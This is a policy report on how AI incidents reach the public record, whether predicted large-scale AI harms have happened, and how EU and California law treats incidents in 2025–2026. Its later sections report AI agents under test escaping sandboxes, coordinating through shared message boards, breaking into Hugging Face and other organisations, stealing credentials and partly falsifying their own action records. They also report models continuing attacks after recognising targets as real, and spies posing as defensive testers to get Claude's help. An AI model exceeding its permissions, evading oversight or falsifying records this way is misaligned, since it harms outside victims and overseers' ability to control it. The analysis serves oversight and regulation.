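First, somebody has to notice the attack. Doctors may blame a virus, and the water company may blame a faulty pump. Then somebody has to trace the attack to a model. Engineers may find the malicious code but be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The evidence is in the developer's logs, but the developer has no reason to connect a conversation about software with sick people in a particular town.

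The developer next has to judge the incident reportable. It probably is in the EU, because the model indirectly led to serious harm to health, but probably isn't in California, because there are only 30 victims and the criminal directed the attack. The developer then has to report it. Gomez and colleagues note that developers can see the early signs of most AI incidents better than anyone else but have the least incentive to report them. Finally, the authority has to publish something about the incident, which it may have no duty to do.

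The table shows how many of 1,000 such events pass each of the five stages. The rates are invented, and each applies only to events that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Events left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 80% | 800 |
| Traced to a model | 30% | 240 |
| Judged reportable | 50% | 120 |
| Reported to the authority | 70% | 84 |
| Published | 50% | 42 |

The detection probability is the chance that a harmful event, once it happens, ends up on record as an AI incident. For the public record it is the product of the five rates:

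0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2%

Although none of the rates in the table is extremely low, the public record would contain only about one event in 24. The authority's own files would contain twice as many events because they don't depend on publication.

On these figures, better ways of linking an attack to a model would raise the detection probability more than tougher penalties for companies that stay silent. If every developer reported every incident it judged reportable, the probability would rise only from 4.2% to 6%. If investigators traced 60% of the attacks they noticed instead of 30%, it would double to 8.4%.

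Journalists can bypass some of these stages by finding a case themselves, but they miss cases too. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, and the record must reach someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. Biases at each filter multiply, as the rates in the example do.

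The chance of detection also varies enormously between incidents. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will almost certainly reach the databases, because it is sudden and obviously related to AI, and a regulator will investigate it. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a much less visible case, in which a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. A single detection probability for all AI incidents would therefore be misleading, which affects what can be inferred from a record without disasters.

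### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured all five rates for any kind of harm, but there are some partial measurements. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, to find out how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

They began with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots and how often the models respond badly. The table shows their results beside the matching entries in the AI Incident Database.

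| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The gap between 12 entries and 4 million conversations exaggerates how much the database misses, because most conversations with a bad response presumably ended without an injury. The 4 million figure is also based on the assumptions that people use all chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that other models respond about as well as OpenAI's. But even if it were ten times too high, the database would contain only a tiny share of the bad responses.

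The entries also misrepresent the trend. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, because usage grew faster than the number of bad responses. A rising count alone can't show whether press attention, usage or the danger of the models has increased.

Databases can also overcount incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Of the 12 matches in the AI Incident Database, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three combined many cases or described a general problem.

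Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a lower bound on harm, since the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number recorded. This is reasonable for most kinds of harm, but the bound is less certain than they suggest, because a database that accepts alleged harm and near harm will include some cases in which nobody was hurt.

Researchers couldn't establish a trend for cyberattacks or for scams that use faked video, because attackers don't announce how often they use AI and failed attacks mostly go unreported. The records are therefore weak on cyber offence, one of the four risks that the EU's Code treats as systemic.

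Developers' own monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This suggests that a company relying only on automatic alerts would miss many incidents. The figure covers problems in running the services, so it can't be used to estimate how many serious harms go unnoticed.

Some harm has no clear beginning or end, so rules written for separate events don't cover it well. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm spread thinly across very many chatbot users. They suggest a method used by banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alert when losses exceed a set level. A chatbot company would similarly report an unusual rise in dangerous conversations. The idea is sensible, but companies would need to agree on what to count, then collect data for long enough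 to know what is usual.

### Near misses and the example of aviation

Gomez and colleagues explain that the international rules on aviation accident investigation (ICAO Annex 13) require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. If two aircraft almost collide because a controller misheard a pilot, investigators can recommend clearer radio procedures before the same mistake causes a fatal collision.

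AI has no comparable arrangement. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and concluded that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

In the EU's Code, Samwald and colleagues require a company to reassess its Safety and Security Framework if a near miss suggests that its model's risks are unacceptable. The company must also include data on near misses in a serious incident report if the near misses are probably connected to that incident. But if no serious incident follows, the company has no deadline for telling the AI Office about the near miss, and may not have to report it at all.

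The case against copying aviation's near-miss reporting is mainly practical. A near miss between aircraft can be defined by the distance between them, but nobody has agreed on how close an AI model must come to causing harm for the incident to count as a near miss. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, its guardrails have worked. If it answers, the person asking may have been a terrorist or someone with no harmful intent, such as a novelist. A rule that covered every such exchange could produce more reports than a regulator could handle.

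A short list of events that must always be reported would avoid much of this trouble. Gomez and colleagues propose that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control over a model should trigger an alert whether or not anyone has been harmed. They base the idea on the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even one case of smallpox. The proposal is persuasive because the developer can often observe these events itself, without finding out what happened to the victims. Deciding what counts as help with a weapon would still take judgement, but far less than deciding how close every suspicious conversation came to a disaster.

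Companies would also need a reason to report honestly. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is a step towards aviation's no-blame principle. But this doesn't prevent regulators or victims from using the facts in a report against the company, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to report as little as the law allows.

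## Have the predicted large-scale harms happened?

Most of the predicted large-scale harms have not happened. By early October 2026, no single event on the public record appeared to have met California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. People use AI to commit fraud and to make sexual images of others without their consent, but those harms consist of many separate cases.

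Sceptics can make a strong case from this record. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download a capable model and run it without a company monitoring its use. If AI made it easy to start an epidemic or black out a city, one of those users would probably have done it by now. Experts and journalists have also raised similar alarms about one new tool after another, and the widespread harm they expected has repeatedly not occurred.

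### Misinformation from language models

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version. One of its main reasons was that people might use the stronger versions to produce misinformation, according to the Knight Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and no wave of misinformation followed. OpenAI's warning was more a precaution than a forecast, since it had not named a date or an amount of harm.

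When Meta openly released LLaMA, a powerful language model, in 2023, several news outlets reported fears of a flood of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan argued at the time that this would not happen, because AI makes misinformation easier to produce but no easier to distribute. After the 2024 elections, they still knew of no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA or another language model to persuade voters on a large scale. They trace the same fear back to 1912, when a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent.

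These false alarms are a good reason to distrust the next prediction of a misinformation crisis, but they are much weaker evidence about other dangers from stronger models. GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page, so there was no reason to expect it to help with a cyberattack.

### AI in the 2024 elections

The election warnings are easier to test because they applied to a specific date. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and claimed that AI was amplifying distorted information that could destabilise societies.

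Kapoor and Narayanan compared such fears with WIRED magazine's database of AI uses in that year's elections around the world. They judged whether each of the 78 cases involved an intent to deceive. They counted a fake video of a candidate saying something he never said as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer or a speech that a campaign had openly translated with AI.

They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the videos had actually been made with a hired actor and no AI. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that misleading content made without AI was seven times as common as AI-generated content in the American campaign.

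Like the incident databases, this database contains only cases that somebody recognised, so a deepfake that fooled everyone would be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps, but point out that another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has only 133 entries despite starting in September 2023.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost comparison also works better for single fakes than for mass production, where it would miss AI's cost advantage. In the best-known American case, a phone message used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made it needed 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator might have charged $300, which a political campaign could easily afford. But at those prices, 10,000 different messages, each about the recipient's own street, would cost $3 million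 with impersonators and $10,000 with AI.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran a series of studies on the same question. In the first, they found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections (17%), according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). The share among completed elections was probably higher, because the 112 included elections that had not yet taken place.

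Researchers studying the elections of summer 2024 confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. They concluded that these cases had not meaningfully affected the results, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

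The American campaign produced far more AI disinformation, though the researchers called the volume relatively moderate. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) describes an analysis they commissioned of how three prominent fakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent people with right-leaning views, and none looked like a bot. The video reached its peak after Elon Musk reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Four of the ten most influential accounts that shared it belonged to news or fact-checking organisations, which seem to have spread it further by debunking it.

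The researchers found no evidence of a measurable effect on the US election result, the news site DIGIT reports. In one survey, however, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their vote. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, but a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed because nobody can observe the same election without the deepfakes.

This is still good evidence that AI did not overwhelm the 2024 elections. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, also found that AI disinformation was less common and less effective than most people had expected.

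Election results are also a narrow measure of harm. When Biden announced on television that he was withdrawing from the presidential race, some people claimed the real broadcast was an AI fake. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) warns that online harassment may discourage people from standing for office, a harm that would not show up in vote counts.

The finding about 2024 may not hold for later elections. *‘Really scary territory’* (2025), published in The Irish Times in July, reported that officials and experts believed AI had begun to affect election results for the first time. It discusses Romania, where the Constitutional Court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after evidence of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. People can coordinate fake accounts without AI, so the annulment alone doesn't establish that AI changed the result. But in a November 2025 update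 from CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, the institute's own researchers described attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk.

### Biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might be able to fill in the missing steps of making biological weapons, and that many more people could then carry out large-scale attacks. The three years ended in July 2026, and there is no public record of a mass-casualty biological attack by a novice using an AI model.

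Amodei, however, was forecasting what people would be able to do, not that somebody would do it by a certain date. The evidence on ability is mixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That does not show that the models do provide such help. A novice who gets correct instructions from a chatbot still has to obtain the materials and keep a culture alive, and a written test of the chatbot can't show whether the novice would succeed.

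Warnings about infrastructure have usually been vaguer about timing. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, concerned harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its supporters could argue for it without claiming that such an attack would happen by a particular year. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools in real cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026, but no public account attributes deaths or losses of a billion dollars to that breach.

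### Which predictions failed?

The table separates the warnings that the record can test from those it cannot.

| Warning | Date | Size of harm | Outcome by October 2026 | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 might help people produce misinformation (OpenAI, 2019) | None | None given | No known wave of misinformation | The fear was exaggerated, but there was no clear forecast |
| LLaMA would cause a deluge of misinformation (news reports, 2023) | None, but apparently soon | A "deluge" | No evidence of large-scale voter persuasion | Yes, so far |
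| AI disinformation could destabilise societies (World Economic Forum, 2024) | Short term | None given | No measurable effect on the 2024 results that researchers studied | Yes, for those elections |
| Novices could become able to carry out large-scale biological attacks (Amodei, 2023) | Two to three years | Large-scale attacks | No known attack; the degree of help is disputed | Unresolved |
| AI could enable attacks on infrastructure (supporters of SB 1047, 2024) | None | Mass casualties or $500 million | No known attack on that scale | Not yet testable |

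The failed predictions are all about misinformation, and the reasons they failed don't carry over well to biological weapons. Voters seek out claims that fit what they already believe, so extra lies have little effect on them, but the harm a pathogen does isn't limited in this way. The failures may still be a reason to doubt predictions about biological weapons if the same people made both sets of predictions by the same method.

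On the other hand, people who issue warnings without dates should not get credit for never having been wrong. If somebody predicts that an AI attack on a power grid will happen "eventually", years without one cannot count against the prediction. Such a warning can justify investigating a danger, but it does little to help a legislator decide how urgent the danger is.

### AI as normal technology

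In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader theory of why the predicted disasters have not happened. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that a new method must first become a useful product, then people must adopt it, and then organisations must rearrange their work around it. They say each step takes time, however quickly laboratories improve their methods.

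Electricity is their main example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, economists still couldn't find the gains in productivity statistics. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before electric power saved them much. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

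Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already knew about. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to find faults before everyone depends on the same software.

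The essay also argues against using probability estimates in AI policy. A car insurer can estimate next year's accidents from millions of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model. Their estimates are therefore personal judgements, which differ by orders of magnitude.

This criticism is largely right, but it applies equally to low estimates, since a 0.001% chance of catastrophe is no easier to defend than a 10% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid assuming that the risk is low. They call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI acting against people's intentions, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help under many assumptions, such as better research,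 incident reporting and stronger defences, over restrictions that make sense only if a particular catastrophe is likely.

Slow adoption is a good argument about accidents and jobs but a poor one about attacks, because a criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may spend three years testing a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 restatement of their position for the Knight Institute. They say their view of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

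Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known sceptics, are fairly optimistic about defence, but even they do not treat the lack of large-scale harm so far as a guarantee about the future. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and although anyone could download them, defenders made them standard safety tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall that early internet worms gave attackers the advantage for a while, and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They think AI could upset the balance between attack and defence again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk".

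Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "extraordinary" intervention. They judge a measure by whether it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, whether it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal democratic procedure. An emergency order banning the release of capable models would meet all three criteria. California's SB 53 is partly precautionary and burdens developers, but the legislature passed it in the normal way and it mainly requires disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their position is therefore a much better argument against licensing AI models than against the laws now in force.

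Others reject the theory altogether. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of the essay's predictions, about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which AI-generated content was as persuasive as text written by people. Experiments with paid participants differ from elections, but the sceptics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as the alarming ones.

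### The demand to show marginal risk

Sceptics often ask what a model adds to existing dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask this about biological weapons. They write that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that information about such weapons is already widely available online, so bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They would rather restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which protects against attackers whether or not they use AI.

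The test is useful because it stops people from blaming AI for everything a criminal does with it. If a forger could have made the same fake without AI for $300, a law against AI fakes will achieve little. But the test can become unreasonable in two ways.

A small increase in the probability of an enormous harm can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000 people from 0.10% to 0.12%. That adds 20 expected deaths a year. An attack would be very unlikely in any given year with or without AI, so an absence of attacks would not show that AI had no effect on the risk.

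Estimates of how much risk a model adds also depend on the baseline. Suppose a determined group has a 1% chance of building a weapon without AI, and each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor could approve all ten because each increase looks small, even though together they raise the chance from 1% to 6%. California's exclusion for public information avoids this problem because it doesn't cover information that other foundation models already provide.

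The main dispute is therefore over the burden of proof. Sceptics want evidence of added danger before the state imposes duties, whereas supporters of testing reply that only the duties will produce that evidence. The supporters seem to have the stronger argument when the requirement is cheap, as a test is, but the sceptics' demand is reasonable for a ban that would deprive millions of people of a useful product.

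### What Newsom rejected

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. His explanation doesn't fit the claim, sometimes made, that the veto was a victory for the view that the dangers are imaginary.

He objected that the bill would have covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. Its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and they applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He feared that such a law would give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

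That is a demand for evidence about where the technology is heading, which is much easier to satisfy than a demand for proven casualties because researchers can gather the evidence before anyone dies. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold. Apparently his objection to such thresholds was not absolute, or he minded them less in a law that mostly requires disclosure.

### Did safeguards prevent the harm?

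Sometimes a predicted harm doesn't happen because people acted on the warning. If a town builds a flood wall after an engineer's warning and then stays dry, the engineer may still have been right. AI developers could similarly argue that precautions prevented the harms they predicted, but this argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others.

OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 model by about nine months out of caution. Far better models have since become freely available, and the expected wave of misinformation did not follow those either, so the delay can't be what prevented it.

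The law may have deterred some deceptive uses of AI in elections. After the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, though a jury acquitted him in 2025. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious or used it for promotion, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It contrasts this explanation with those based on the cost, quality and distribution of fakes, including Kapoor and Narayanan's.

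*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence from 2024, emphasises instead that mass audiences are hard to persuade of anything and that people's circumstances shape their votes much more. Both explanations are probably partly true, but they support different forecasts. If voters are hard to persuade, better fakes will change little. But if fear of punishment restrained the people making the fakes, deception could increase once they expect to get away with it.

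For biological weapons, the safeguards that companies added in 2025 may have stopped an attack, but outsiders have no count of prevented attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so an attacker blocked by a company's filter today may soon get the same help from a downloadable model. The safeguards can therefore explain the lack of attacks only if attackers needed the newest models. Older barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining and handling dangerous materials, probably explain more.

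### Harms that are already happening

Bengio and colleagues say some risks of AI are already materialising. They consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of others without their consent, but they lack systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. So nobody can say with confidence whether AI-assisted fraud has cost victims more than $1 billion in total, or how much of it would have happened anyway.

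Even an accurate total would not show whether the harm qualifies under California's SB 53, which requires it to come from a single incident. A court might also not accept the humiliation and distress caused by sexual images as serious injury, and a model that makes them at a user's request has not escaped anyone's control.

The EU's definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and Grok's users made enough sexualised images for the harm to count as large-scale in any ordinary sense. But much weaker image generators can make the same images, so the Commission would have trouble calling this a systemic risk under the narrower reading of the Act.

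Kapoor and Narayanan also count non-consensual images and child sexual abuse material among the real dangers of AI. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than sudden catastrophes. Their reading of the record supports placing less emphasis on the Code's four dangers and more on the harms its drafters left off the mandatory list.

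## What did the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed that AI models can break into the computers of outside organisations, in several cases without anyone telling them to. The incidents involved cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four dangers that sceptics think get too much attention. No incident is known to have injured anybody, but some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

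### Spies using Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into only a small number of them. It had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions for each target. Most public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic itself. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts, warned the victims it had identified, and published a report about two months later.

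### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, with no human attacker involved. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no open route to the internet.

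Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service and found a way to reach the internet through it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents could already produce correct answers by cheating, but assumed that the program would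 also check how they had obtained them. The program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, so the known harm is the stolen data and the work of rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

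METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. However, METR states that it left out nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. The responders fixed the weakness they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet by another route.

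### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, had misunderstood each other about how the environment was set up. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

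- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had mistaken for the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it continued. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. It wrote that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The software ran on 15 systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company.
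- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that the comparison was not controlled. This caution is justified, because each model faced a different scenario and even the newest broke into a real company before it stopped.

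### Cases that emerged later

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the programming language Ruby. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that researchers disclosed the attack on 11 September. On 5 September, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki incident for weeks.

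OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). How serious this was depends mainly on whether the agents saw or changed anyone's health records.

The problem extends beyond two companies. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But a mention in a speech is weak evidence of how much harm followed.

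### How long discovery took

The table counts days from the first known break-in. Where only the month is known, it gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Until the developer knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Unclear | About two months after Anthropic noticed |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | 9 days | 5 days from Hugging Face; 10 days from OpenAI |
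| Anthropic's three break-ins, the earliest in April 2026 | 85 to 114 days | 91 to 120 days |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Unclear | 103 to 133 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly. According to Dubach, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its main systems. But when it published its disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI made the connection to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. The alert that started its investigation on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the break-in. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

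Of Anthropic's victims, the two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. They learned of them only because OpenAI had published an account of its own tests and Anthropic had then checked old records. Of the five stages between a harmful event and the public record, they failed at an earlier one than Hugging Face, which noticed the attack on it but could not trace it to a model.

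### Do the events meet the legal definitions?

On the known facts, none of these events comes close to California's thresholds for catastrophic risk. Whether they count as reportable incidents is less clear.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? | Realised catastrophic risk? | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Arguable; depends on what the spies took | No; it happened before SB 53 took effect | No | Only if the actual harm was not serious |
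| Hugging Face | Probably under the Code; arguable under the Act | Arguable, because agents evaded controls and altered records | No | Yes, for a much larger attack |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Arguable, especially if the database held Europeans' personal data | Probably not; no known injury or deception of Anthropic | No | Yes |
| RubyGems | Unclear | Probably not, unless the agents deceived OpenAI | No | Probably |
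| Wiki in Graz | Doubtful | Probably not | No | Perhaps |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful, unless it affected rights under EU law | Probably not, without an injury | No | Depends on what the agents could reach |

The incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta are not in the table because classifying them would require details of what their agents did and whom they harmed.

The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest candidate under both the Code and the Act. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the break-in was surely one for Hugging Face. Under the Act, the Commission would probably have to show serious harm to property. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the break-in as direct harm to property, but the monitor generates such explanations automatically, so a court would have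 little reason to rely on them.

In California, the case depends on whether the models deceived their developer. METR found that agents researched how to edit or delete records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. OpenAI has a possible defence, because the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than its safety staff. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception would help it less, because this test was designed to measure hacking. A regulator would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

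The break-in also came close to causing something worse. OpenAI reports that agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for inclusion. Nobody merged or released it. A malicious change that reached Hugging Face's users could have spread to a great many organisations, though there is no evidence that the agents were aiming for that.

OpenAI's reports to the EU show how unclear the duty to report incidents is. The Commission confirmed in September that the company had filed an incident report about the wiki. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required what appears to be the same report. Yet a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about the attack on RubyGems, a software registry.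 On the known facts, that attack is more serious than the messages on the wiki.

### Does the EU Act cover models under test?

Lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules apply to these events. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. As Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains, the exemption does not cover testing under real-world conditions. OpenAI didn't intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, but they attacked a real company's servers.

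According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules while a model is being tested. In the official's interpretation, the Act applies if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official thought had happened with Hugging Face.

This seems sensible as policy, since a break-in harms the victim whether or not the model was on sale, but it is harder to derive from the Act's text. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a company could argue that it had never become that model's provider under the Act. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and was already on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than the version customers could buy.

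The incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, people familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On this narrower basis, the Commission would be enforcing a duty the company has because of its released models, and the escape would be evidence that the company had neglected that duty.

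California avoids most of this difficulty, because SB 53 doesn't depend on a model's release, so an internal model can fall under it.

### What have regulators done?

The duties under EU law already applied when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until then, the AI Office could engage with companies only informally. The Financial Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July.

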